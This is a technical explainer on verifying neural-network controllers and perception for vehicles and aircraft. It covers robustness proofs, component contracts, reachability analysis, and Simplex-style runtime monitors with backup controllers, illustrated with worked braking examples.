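A proof of robustness doesn't show that the label is right. If a network labels a pedestrian as a lamp post in a photo and in every slightly altered version of it, the network is robust on that photo. People can restrict the check to photos that they have labelled themselves, but then the proof covers only those photos and slightly altered versions of them, not a new photo of a pedestrian in a different coat and a different place.

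The region around each input is also very small. For the vision transformers, each colour value may change by one step out of 255. Another set of properties, for indoor robots, covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. The example car travels that far in half a microsecond at 20 m/s.

Proofs can cover larger regions only if the network is trained for them, which makes it less accurate. One network in the competition, which classifies small photos into ten categories and was trained to resist changes of 2 steps, labels 83.5% of test photos correctly. A network of the same design trained for 8 steps labels 57.2% correctly, and is both correct and provably robust on 35.5%.

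One way to get closer to a meaningful property is to define the set of images with a second network that generates them. In one benchmark, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the rest of the scene, and produces a camera image of a vehicle that far ahead. Another network then estimates the distance from the image. The property is that the estimate stays close to the input distance, which is much nearer to what automatic braking requires. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the benchmark's 21 properties, found counterexamples to 12 and left one undecided. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that real cameras produce similar ones.

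A network whose inputs are a gap and a speed has none of these difficulties. The property about braking at 2 m/s² follows directly from the stopping condition, and current tools can easily handle a network of that size. The proof would still cover only a single decision based on correct measurements. Determining whether the car stays safe over many decisions, and with an imperfect camera, requires analyzing the closed loop.

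### Size and language models

The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, maintains a widely used software-testing library and does not object to proofs in general. He argues that even a small model of a few billion parameters is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle, and that treating its floating-point numbers as real numbers makes any conclusion irrelevant. The first claim is broadly right, although the number of parameters is only part of the difficulty. The second is too strong for ordinary networks, given Murray's results at the usual settings.

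α,β-CROWN proved all of the properties for VGG-16 but little more than half of those for the two vision transformers, although VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only one pixel change, and the people who proposed the transformer properties had filtered out the easy cases. Transformers also multiply intermediate results by one another, and straight lines enclose these products less tightly than they enclose a ReLU. According to Murray, researchers have applied the single-number check to models with billions of parameters. The check is fast at that size, but it only shows that a classifier's answer is stable under small changes.

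Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin verified a network with one very wide layer, whose weights take up 4 gigabytes, and needed almost 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor. Dividing the work between two processors halved that. But during branch and bound, the slopes that α-CROWN adjusts for every neuron take up more memory than the weights, and extra processors don't reduce the number of cases.

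Large language models are transformers, and the best results so far cover small parts of small transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proven bounds for single attention layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, at about one second per sample. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, also work one layer at a time, in models with up to about 2 billion parameters. They bound the difference between a layer and a simpler network that researchers use to interpret it, for all the points between a word and its synonyms.

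Ladner and Althoff say that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model, because the bounds widen at every layer until they are too loose to be useful. They propose to verify each block separately and then show that every possible output of one block lies within the region verified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, their regions were about five times too small for this. Better tools might make the regions large enough, but they can't prove a property that is false. For example, GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases when Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym.

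Choosing a region is harder for text than for a car's speed. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a verifier that only queries the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all, so a proof needs a region with structure that the verifier can exploit. The sentence classifiers in the competition have such a region. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the region is the smallest box that contains the numbers for a set of paraphrases. But the tools verify only the 4,000-parameter classifier that takes those numbers as input, not the language model that produces them. A counterexample may also be a point in the box that no sentence produces.

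Some researchers settle for probabilities instead. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes ways to bound how often a model produces rare unsafe outputs. The simplest version is also used in quality control. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no unsafe answer, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. This bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, so it doesn't cover an attacker, who chooses prompts deliberately and may need only one that works.

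For machines that contain such models, Zheng and colleagues recommend concentrating proofs on the parts whose correct behaviour people can specify and check independently. In the example car, that could mean a small verified network for braking, or a check on every acceleration the network proposes, with no proof about the network itself.

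## Combining component contracts into a guarantee for the whole system

Whether the car ever hits the obstacle depends on its camera, perception network and brakes, as well as on the network that chooses the acceleration. Engineers connect these components with contracts, each of which pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about its behavior.

### Contracts, refinement and composition

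*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) defines contracts in terms of traces. A trace records the states of a system and its surroundings step by step, and it satisfies a contract if the assumption implies the guarantee on that trace. A component satisfies the contract if all its possible traces do. Suppose a perception system has the contract "if visibility is at least 100 metres, the measured gap is within 0.5 metres of the true gap". A trace in thick fog satisfies this contract even if the system reports an empty road, because the assumption is false.

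One contract refines another if its guarantee is at least as strong and its assumptions are no more demanding. A camera system that is accurate to 0.3 metres whenever visibility is at least 50 metres can replace the one above, and the carmaker doesn't have to redo the proof about the controller.

Composition joins the contracts of connected components into one contract for the whole car. When one component's assumption relies on another's guarantee, the guarantee must imply the assumption. Any assumption that no component fulfils becomes an assumption of the car's contract.

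| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Visibility of at least 100 m | Measured gap within 0.5 m of the true gap |
| Brakes | Dry road | Deceleration of 4 m/s² on command |
| Controller | Measured gap within 0.5 m, brakes deliver 4 m/s², room to stop at the start | Always leaves room to stop |
| Whole car | Visibility of at least 100 m, dry road, room to stop at the start | Never hits the obstacle |

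The controller has to allow for the measurement error. At 10 m/s, full acceleration for one cycle is safe if the true gap is at least 14.02 metres. The true gap may be up to 0.5 metres shorter than the measured one, so the controller must require a measured gap of at least 14.52 metres. With the old threshold of 14.02 metres, a true gap of 13.6 metres could be measured as 14.1, and the car would accelerate. A cycle later it would need 13.0 metres to stop but have only 12.6.

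The contract also has to specify when the measurement applies. If the image is 0.05 seconds old, a car at 10 m/s has travelled another half metre. An error of 0.1 m/s in the measured speed would add a further 0.27 metres to the threshold.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) requires a perception contract to allow for every output of the real perception system, at least in part of the environment, and the closed loop to preserve its invariant whichever of those outputs occurs. This partly avoids the problem that nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, because engineers can work backwards from the controller and specify how large an error in the distance to an obstacle it can tolerate. They still need to know the true distance in each test, and a network that misses the obstacle entirely also violates the contract.

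Many safety proofs apparently take accurate sensing for granted. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of assumptions in research on such systems, found that assumptions about perception accompany safety guarantees less often than guarantees about feasibility or performance.

### Circular assumptions

Composition can go wrong when two components rely on each other. Suppose perception is accurate as long as the car stays below 20 m/s, because motion blurs the image at higher speeds. The controller sets the speed from the measured gap and keeps the car below 20 m/s as long as perception is accurate. These two contracts do not guarantee that the car stays below 20 m/s. A car travelling at 25 m/s with blurred images satisfies both, because both assumptions are false.

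*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses contracts in which, at every time step, a component may rely on its assumption and must meet its guarantee. If two such contracts each assume what the other guarantees, the contracts alone don't rule out both guarantees failing from the start.

Engineers can avoid this circularity by reasoning about one cycle at a time. They show that the car starts below 20 m/s, that perception is accurate in any cycle when the car is below that speed, and that accurate perception in one cycle keeps the car below that speed in the next. The starting speed makes perception accurate in the first cycle, which keeps the speed low in the second, and so on, as with any invariant. This works only because perception affects the speed one cycle later. If each guarantee depended on the other within the same cycle, the argument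 would have no starting point.

### Why 99.9% of frames is not enough

Nobody can yet prove that a camera network measures every gap on a real road to within 0.5 metres. Suppose tests show that it does so in 99.9% of frames. At 10 frames a second, the car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so we would expect 36 of them to have larger errors. If the errors were independent, the probability of an hour without any would be about 2 in 10¹⁶, and a five-second stop would have about a 5% chance of including at least one.

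The percentage also doesn't show how the violations are distributed. A single bad frame at 10 m/s reduces the car's stopping room by at most about 1.5 metres, which a larger margin could cover. But if low sun dazzles the camera for 36 frames in a row, a car at 20 m/s travels 72 metres in that time.

A more useful contract limits how many errors can occur close together. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* describes a safety guarantee that holds if at most *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements are missing. For the car, suppose at most one of any two consecutive measurements is missing, and the controller repeats its last command when this happens. Up to 0.2 seconds can then pass between decisions, which raises the threshold at 10 m/s to 16.06 metres, including the allowance for measurement error. The higher threshold protects the car from missing measurements, but not from wrong ones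 that look normal.

Vin and colleagues assign probabilities to whole runs instead of individual frames. If a contract requires the error to stay within 0.5 metres throughout, a run fails if the error exceeds that limit in even one frame. Engineers can combine these probabilities without assuming that components fail independently. If perception and brakes each meet their contracts in at least 99% of runs, at most 2% of runs include a failure of either, so both contracts hold in at least 98%. With 20 such components, the bound falls to 80%.

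### Combining proofs with tests

Vin and colleagues applied this approach to a simulated emergency-braking system that takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. They assumed that the manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car in front is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate even if the camera's reading is wrong.

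These conditions covered 35% of the scenarios, so the researchers could use all their simulation time on the other 65%. They proved in Lean that the safety filter brakes when the measured distance is too short, and assumed that the brakes perform as specified in at least 99% of runs. After eight hours of simulation, they could conclude with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of runs. Simulation without the sensor guarantees gave a lower bound of 91.55% in the same time, which the combined method exceeded within 15 minutes.

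Even the improved bound of 94.59% allows a failure in about one run out of 18. The study also simulated the camera by adding random noise to the true distance, instead of using a trained perception network.

### TaxiNet, a camera network in a closed loop

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for steering aircraft on the ground, uses a neural network to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline from an image taken by a camera on the wing. A controller uses these estimates to steer, which changes the next image. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) tested the system in 30-second simulations against Boeing's requirement that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

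Collins Aerospace built a design that did not depend on proving anything about the network. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes contracts for the surrounding architecture and monitors that use GPS, inertial sensors and conventional image processing and can slow or stop the aircraft. To provoke errors, the engineers trained a network only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

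In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) wanted to find the probability that the aircraft would ever stray more than 8 metres from the centreline. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network produced each output in each true state, based on 11,108 images. The network classified the heading correctly, out of three classes, for 70% of the images. When the true class was 0, it output 0 in 67.5% of cases, 1 in 30.4% and 2 in 2.1%.

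Together with simple models of the aircraft and controller, the table forms a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A program can then calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The table's size doesn't depend on the network's, so the method also works for networks far too large for the verifiers in the previous section.

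However, the chain samples the network's answer independently at each step. A shadow that misleads the network in one image will probably mislead it in the next. For an aircraft that stays in heading class 0, the probability of five wrong answers in a row is 0.4% in the chain, but it could be as high as 32.5% if a single cause produced all five.

The method also assumes that lighting and other conditions match those in the test images. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues report that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They therefore use a separate table for each condition and calculate bounds that hold for any order of bright and dark periods. *CUBICS* (2026) similarly gives a component a separate contract for each situation, but leaves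 combining the contracts of several components to future work.

Watson and colleagues prefer probabilities partly because a contract doesn't measure the danger once a component violates it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead assumes the worst case for TaxiNet, in which the network's estimates can be wrong by any amount. Steering can't be safe under that assumption, so the analysis has to determine which errors the network must avoid.

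### Reachable sets and how their errors grow

If a network controls the car from numbers such as distance and speed, tools can analyse the closed loop without probabilities. They start with the set of all possible initial states and calculate a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later. They repeat this up to a chosen time, called the horizon. If none of these reachable sets contains a collision, the car can't collide before the horizon.

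Each calculated set is usually a little too large, and the next step starts from that enlarged set. Suppose a car is up to 1 metre to the left or right of the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller halves the deviation. A tool that bounds the deviation and the correction separately must also include the case of a car that is 1 metre to the left and moves another half metre left. It therefore calculates a maximum deviation of 1.5 metres after one step and 58 metres after ten, when the true maximum is about 1 millimetre.

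Rotation causes another error, called wrapping, in tools that store sets as boxes with sides parallel to the axes. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest such box around it has sides 1.41 times as long. After ten rounds of turning the latest box and enclosing it in a new one, the box's sides are 32 times as long as the square's, although the square has not grown.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces the first kind of error by treating the network and the equations of motion as a single calculation, which preserves the connection between the car's deviation and the controller's correction. Its tool, CLIPPER, starts with boxes and tracks connections across several steps only where the boxes are too loose to prove the requirement.

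CLIPPER was tested on 12 problems, converted to discrete time steps. It proved the requirement in six of the eight problems where the requirement holds and calculated reachable sets for the four where it doesn't. The best of the other tools, CORA from the Technical University of Munich, produced results for eight of the 12. CORA was faster on three problems in which a vehicle turns, probably because its more flexible shapes are less affected by wrapping.

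### The closed-loop competition of 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four tools analysed 12 systems controlled by neural networks, some with several controllers or requirements. No network had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the time horizons ranged from 0.4 to 40 seconds.

| Tool | Cases reported | Proved | Violation found | Undecided |
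|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The fourth tool, immrax, reported six cases, but it analysed networks that react continuously instead of at fixed intervals. The table somewhat overstates the tools' performance because it leaves out some failures. For example, JuliaReach could not verify one of the two navigation controllers, and that case is missing from its list. The systems were the same as in 2025, and the tools solved almost the same cases.

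One of the systems resembles the example car. A network of 100 neurons controls a car travelling at about 30 m/s behind another car, which suddenly slows down. All four tools proved that the car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds, and none took more than 3.2 seconds to do so. But the network receives exact distances and speeds, and five seconds is less than the 7.5 seconds the example car would need to stop from 30 m/s.

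Verification is harder over longer horizons and when the controller makes decisions more often. One controller balances a pole on a cart and updates its command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA proved the requirement only after the range of each of the four starting values was narrowed to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original set of starting states. No tool solved a 40-second spacecraft docking problem. CORA's simulations of it looked stable, but the reachable set it computed grew too large to be useful.

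The choice of training method can make a controller much easier to verify. For a robot that drives around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained network and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states. A carmaker that intends to verify a controller should plan for verification before training it.

### Certificates without a time limit

Reachable sets give no guarantee beyond the time horizon unless a later set fits inside the starting set, in which case the same argument can repeat forever. A barrier certificate needs no time horizon. It is a function of the system's state that is non-negative in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and it never changes from non-negative to negative as the system runs.

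The margin *M* = 2*bd* − *v*² is a barrier certificate for the example car. It starts at or above zero, and it is negative whenever the car has passed the obstacle, because *d* is then negative. The proof of the braking condition showed that no permitted cycle can make *M* negative.

A Lyapunov certificate is a function that shows that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step until the system gets there. For the car that halves its deviation *x* from the lane centre at each step, *x*² works because it falls to a quarter of its previous value each time.

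For complicated systems, researchers may train a second neural network as the certificate. Training checks the certificate's conditions only at sampled states, so a verifier has to establish them for the whole region. If the verifier finds a counterexample, researchers can add it to the training data and retrain the network. As with an AI-written proof, nobody has to trust the process that produced the certificate. But the verifier has to analyse the controller, the equations of motion and the certificate together, which is harder than analysing the controller alone.

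### What a contract for a learned component can rest on

The value of a contract depends on the evidence that the component satisfies it.

| Evidence | Example | What it covers | What makes it invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved bound | Small network that receives a gap and a speed | Every input in a stated region | An input outside the region, or a changed network |
| Statistical bound | Camera network tested on representative scenes | Runs under the same conditions, with a stated probability and confidence | New weather, lighting, camera or network |
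| Monitored assumption | Perception on an open road | Whatever follows while the assumption holds | A violation that the monitor misses |

A guarantee for the whole car usually combines all three, and it is no stronger than the evidence it needs from each component. A Lean proof about the controller can't turn a statistical bound on perception into a certainty. Engineers should also choose assumptions that the car can check. A sensor can estimate visibility, but the car can't check whether a measured gap is within 0.5 metres of the true one without a second, independent measurement.

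### A proposal for foundation models

In an October 2026 research agenda, Zheng and colleagues propose contracts for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that interpret images and language. Under such a contract, the model would output a structured description of the scene, with the certainty of each item and the conditions under which it is valid. If those conditions did not hold, the model would have to output "unknown". Foundation models could also draft the contracts, but independent tools and people would check them.

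Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a written contract is not a guarantee. If the model leaves a pedestrian out of its description, the planner may choose a path that is provably safe only if that pedestrian is absent. They consider combining contracts an open problem when perception is probabilistic, and warn against merging proofs, test results and field data into a single confidence score.

They also hope that contracts will make updates easier, because engineers would not have to verify the whole car again if a new model satisfied the old contract. This would save less work than it seems to, because a new version of a vision model may respond differently to any image. Engineers would have to repeat the tests behind its statistical bound and could reuse only the evidence about the other components.

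## Putting a monitor and a backup controller around a learned controller

The contract for the example car requires the controller to always leave room to stop. Engineers usually can't prove that a large neural network does this. The Simplex architecture surrounds the network with a few simple parts that control which of its commands reach the pedals, which lets engineers prove that the combined system always leaves room to stop.

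### The parts of the Simplex architecture

The learned controller proposes a command in every cycle. A monitor predicts whether that command could take the system out of the safe set, the states from which the backup controller can keep it safe. If it could, a switch passes on the backup controller's command instead. For the example car, the backup controller brakes fully and the safe set is *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*).

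*Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, uses the same backup and formula for a small rover. It lists three ways for a monitor to make its prediction. The monitor can shrink the safe set by the most the state could change in one cycle and reject every command outside the smaller set. If each command has only one possible outcome, the monitor can simulate one cycle. Otherwise, it can calculate all the states the system could reach before the next decision.

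### What has to be proved

The safety argument needs four facts:

1. The car starts in the safe set.
2. No state in the safe set is a collision.
3. The backup controller keeps the car in the safe set from any state in it.
4. Any command that the monitor permits keeps the car in the safe set until the next decision.

In each cycle, the car either follows a permitted command or brakes. In both cases it is still in the safe set at the next decision, so it never leaves the set. The earlier proof about the car's margin established the last three facts.

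The fourth fact is about commands regardless of their source, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. They still have to make sure that the network can't bypass the switch or crash the computer that runs the monitor.

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, NASA work by Slagel, White and colleagues, proves a general version of this argument in the proof assistant PVS. The proof treats the learned controller as a black box with a speed limit. The rule allows up to *τ* seconds between checks and requires the engineer to prove three things: First, the system starts in a safe state that satisfies either the monitor's condition or a handover condition. Second, while the learned controller is in control, the system stays safe and satisfies the handover condition whenever the monitor's condition fails. Third, the backup controller keeps the system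 safe starting from any state that satisfies the handover condition.

In one of the rule's three drone flight examples, two drones fly towards each other and the backup controller moves one sideways. If the drones must stay 10 metres apart, each flies at up to 15 m/s, the sideways acceleration is 5 m/s² and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the backup controller has to take over when they are 73 metres apart. Moving 10 metres sideways takes 2 seconds, and the wait between checks can add another 0.1 seconds. The drones approach each other by up to 63 metres in that time, and the required 10-metre separation brings the total to 73 metres.

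In another example, one drone follows another, and the threshold seems too short. Suppose the follower closes the gap at up to 10 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s² and has a monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds. It can come 1 metre closer before the next check and another 12.5 metres closer while braking, so it needs 13.5 metres on top of the minimum distance. The paper's formula gives 12.48 metres. Either the formula has a misprint or the PVS model differs from the written description, so engineers should check the PVS files before using this threshold.

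### The car near 14.02 metres

Suppose the network in the example car behaves as badly as it can and proposes full acceleration in every cycle.

| Time | Gap | Speed | Stopping distance | Gap needed for full acceleration | Command applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 15.09 m | 9.8 m/s | 12.01 m | 13.49 m | Accelerate |
| 0.1 s | 14.10 m | 10.0 m/s | 12.50 m | 14.02 m | Accelerate |
| 0.2 s | 13.09 m | 10.2 m/s | 13.01 m | 14.55 m | Brake |
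| 0.3 s | 12.09 m | 9.8 m/s | 12.01 m | 13.49 m | Brake |
| 0.4 s | 11.13 m | 9.4 m/s | 11.05 m | 12.47 m | Brake |

At 0.1 seconds the car has 8.5 centimetres more than it needs to accelerate for another cycle and then stop, so the monitor permits the acceleration. At 0.2 seconds the car can still stop in time, but it couldn't after another cycle of acceleration, so the monitor overrides the network. If the car then keeps braking, it stops 8.5 centimetres from the obstacle. If the monitor had acted one cycle later, or the brakes had taken an extra 0.1 seconds to respond, the car would have hit the obstacle at about 3.4 m/s.

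A generous safety margin can trigger the switch to the backup controller too early. With 5 metres added to the threshold, a car travelling at 10 m/s would have to brake fully at 19 metres from the obstacle and would stop 6.5 metres short of it. The network could have braked at a comfortable 2.7 m/s² from the same point and stopped half a metre short. Needless hard braking is unpleasant for the passengers and dangerous for anyone driving close behind.

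### Checking a fresh backup plan in every cycle

A backup controller that steers an aircraft through traffic is harder to verify than one that simply brakes fully. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup controller. In every cycle, an unverified planner produces a complete plan that starts with the learned controller's command and then brings the system to safety. For the car, the plan could be to accelerate for one cycle and then brake until it stops.

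The monitor simulates each plan and accepts it only if the system would stay safe forever. It stores the accepted plan and carries out the first command. If the next plan fails the check or arrives late, the system continues with the stored one. In the table above, the monitor would accept the plan at 14.10 metres, reject the next one at 13.09 metres, and carry out the remaining braking from the earlier plan.

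The proof uses the invariant that the stored plan is safe from the current state. This holds because the system starts with a safe plan, carrying out part of a safe plan leaves a safe remainder, and the monitor replaces a plan only with another safe one. The theorem would also hold for a monitor that rejected every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the learned controller keeps control throughout if its commands always leave some safe plan available, the planner always finds one, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

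They tested the method on simulated F-16s that started evenly spaced around a circle and flew towards the opposite side at the same altitude. The planner used neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that mostly deals with one other aircraft at a time. Each aircraft ran the networks for each of the others and followed the advice about the closest one. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet.

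| Aircraft | Diameter of circle | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone failed because they let aircraft come within 500 feet of each other, which aviation counts as a near collision. With four, the networks kept the aircraft safe but sent them on much longer detours than necessary. With Black-Box Simplex, 15 aircraft ended up flying in something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

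These are a few chosen scenarios in which the monitor's model matched the simulated aircraft exactly. Computing time is also a problem. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so if it simulated 15 in turn, it could project each one only about seven seconds ahead in a two-second cycle. Crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Simpler systems are much faster to check. Calculating all the possible paths for seven robots with slightly uncertain positions and speeds took about 1.5 milliseconds.

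### Filters that alter a command as little as possible

When a Simplex monitor rejects a command, the car brakes fully even if a slightly gentler acceleration would have been safe. A barrier-function filter instead applies the permitted command closest to the proposed one. Like a barrier certificate, it uses a function that is negative outside the safe set. For the car, this function can be the spare distance, *d* − *v*²/(2*b*).

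The filter lets the function shrink by only a limited fraction per cycle, for instance a fifth. At 10 m/s and 15 metres from the obstacle, the car has 2.5 metres to spare and may use 0.5 metres in the next cycle. Holding its speed would use 1 metre, so the filter makes it brake at 2.0 m/s². The spare distance can't become negative, because at least four fifths of it is left after every cycle.

The next table compares the two methods at 10 m/s when the network proposes an acceleration of 2 m/s².

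| Gap | Simplex applies | Filter applies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.0 m/s² | 1.9 m/s² |
| 17 m | 2.0 m/s² | −0.4 m/s² |
| 15 m | 2.0 m/s² | −2.0 m/s² |
| 13.7 m | −4.0 m/s² | −3.0 m/s² |
| 12.5 m | −4.0 m/s² | −4.0 m/s² |

The filter intervenes earlier but more smoothly. Engineers can delay the intervention by letting the spare distance shrink faster, but this requires harder braking later.

A filter needs a formula for the safe set and an accurate model, and it has to solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle. This is trivial when the only command is an acceleration. Mehmood and colleagues warn that for systems with many commands, the problem may have no solution in some cycle or the solver may perform poorly, and the system may then become unsafe.

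### Shields computed from a discrete model

A shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions. If the model has finitely many states and actions, a program can compute the shield in advance.

Suppose the car moves along a row of cells. In each step it can change its speed by at most one cell per step, then moves at the new speed. The program first marks every collision as bad. It then marks any state in which every action leads to a bad state, and repeats this until nothing changes. At speed 2 with no free cell ahead, the car moves one cell forward even if it brakes, and hits the obstacle, so the state is bad. At speed 3 with two free cells, braking leads to speed 2 with none, so that state is bad too. At speed 3 with three free cells, the car can stop in time only if it brakes now, so the shield permits only braking.

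The engineers don't have to find an invariant or design a backup controller, because the computation supplies both. However, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, two variables give 10,000 states, but the 16 variables of one simulated F-16 would give 10³². The model also has to round every measurement to the less favourable value, so large cells cause needless interventions.

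### Returning control to the learned controller

In early Simplex designs, the backup controller stayed in charge until a person re-enabled the main controller. Returning control automatically is more useful but can cause rapid switching. If the example car were following another car, braking would widen the gap, the monitor would return control, and the network might immediately accelerate again. This cycle could repeat, jolting the passengers several times a second.

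Phan and colleagues prevent this by making the condition for returning control to the learned controller stricter than the condition for letting it keep control. At full speed, their rover's backup controller takes over if the rover would otherwise come within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. Another solution is to simulate the learned controller for several cycles and return control only if the monitor would not have to intervene.

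The system also retrains the network while the backup controller is in charge. The network keeps producing commands, which the system simulates but does not carry out. Unsafe commands receive a large penalty. The safety proof still holds during retraining because it does not depend on the network.

The simulated rover had 32 distance sensors and had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. In 10,000 runs from random starting points, the backup controller took over in 456. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without a backup controller on 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unsafe action in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After about 71,000 updates, it proposed an unsafe action in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. Even 3 million more steps of ordinary training helped less. But the obstacles were always in the same places, so the test mostly shows how well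 the network learned one course.

Their second system controls an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. The backup controller can only turn off the pump, because nothing can remove insulin that the patient has already received. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network. The backup controller took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test of 1,000 runs without the backup controller, the original network made an unsafe proposal in every run, and the retrained network never made one. The guarantee covers only low blood sugar, since turning off the pump can't correct high blood sugar.

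In another of their experiments, a network learned to balance a pendulum behind a monitor. When training replaced each unsafe command with the backup controller's command and taught the network only from the replacement, the network proposed an unsafe command in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. When training instead penalised the network for proposing unsafe commands, it proposed none. A network that is never trained on the consequences of its unsafe commands may come to depend on the monitor.

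The monitor can also intervene needlessly because the safe set is smaller than it could be. Verification tools overestimate where a system might go, so they fail to recognise some safe states. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, enlarge the safe set during operation. When the learned controller issues a command that would take the system to a state outside the set, the backup controller takes over, and a program analyses whether the backup could also have kept the system safe starting from that state. If so, the program adds the state to the set, and the monitor permits it next time. If not, the program looks for a short sequence of commands that leads from that state back to the known safe set.

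| Variant | Response to an unacceptable command | What engineers need |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The backup controller takes over | A verified backup controller and its safe set |
| Black-Box Simplex | The stored plan continues | An accurate model, fast simulation and a safe first plan |
| Barrier-function filter | The filter applies the nearest permitted command | A formula for the safe set and an optimisation problem with a solution |
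| Shield | The shield blocks or replaces the action | A model with a manageable number of states |
| Neural Simplex | The backup controller takes over and the network retrains | A Simplex system, a simulator and a condition for returning control |
| Adaptive Simplex | The backup controller takes over and the safe set may grow | A Simplex system and an analysis that can run during operation |

For the example car, plain Simplex or a filter is enough, since one short formula describes the safe set. Black-Box Simplex is worth the computation when the backup has to find a way through traffic.

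### Experience with real aircraft

The F-16 collision-avoidance system, in service since 2014, rescued an unconscious pilot in 2016 and is the best evidence that this approach works outside a simulator. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an aviation standard for runtime assurance, uses this kind of system as a worked example, with the pilot as the unverified controller. The system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft's path is clear of the ground.

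This success transfers only partly to neural networks. A trained pilot rarely flies towards the ground, so the system seldom has to act. A badly trained network could drive a machine to the edge of its safe set every few seconds, and a small error in the monitor would then matter much more. Avoiding the ground is also relatively easy, because the ground doesn't move and pulling up is usually a good response.

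The taxiing system from Collins Aerospace used a neural network. When its monitors' results were uncertain, the system could slow the aircraft instead of stopping it on the runway. This shortened the stopping distance and gave the monitors and the network time to improve their estimates. To estimate the distance from the centreline, the system used GPS, or conventional image processing if GPS was missing or less accurate. If both failed, it used inertial sensors. Cofer reports that engineers used formal specifications to generate the software for choosing between these sources and for ordering the aircraft to slow down or halt, and that this software had proofs of correctness. He gives no figures for how often the monitors intervened correctly or needlessly.

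### How the protection can fail

Every variant needs a safe action for the backup controller to take. A car can usually stop, although stopping in a motorway lane may cause an accident, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Cofer also asks whether engineers can define monitors and backup controllers that are easier to verify than the network. For some hazards they probably can't. A monitor that protects pedestrians has to detect them, which is the task that required a neural network.

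A monitor that uses the same sensors as the network can make the same mistakes. If the camera in the example car overestimates every gap by 2 metres, the monitor makes the same decisions as in the table, but 2 metres closer to the obstacle, and the car hits it at about 3.9 m/s. Separate sensors help only if the same conditions don't cause errors in all of them. The guarantee also fails if the brakes are weaker than in the model, so braking strength needs its own check during operation.

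Several machines can interfere with one another even if each has a correct monitor. Suppose the example car brakes fully from 10 m/s and another car is following 5 metres behind at the same speed. If the second car starts braking 0.1 seconds later and manages only 3 m/s², it needs 17.67 metres to stop but has only 17.5, so it hits the first car. The first car's monitor prevented a collision with the obstacle but caused one behind it. Mehmood and colleagues avoid such conflicts by checking one joint plan for all the aircraft. This requires every aircraft to share its position and follow the plan, which a carmaker can't expect of other drivers.

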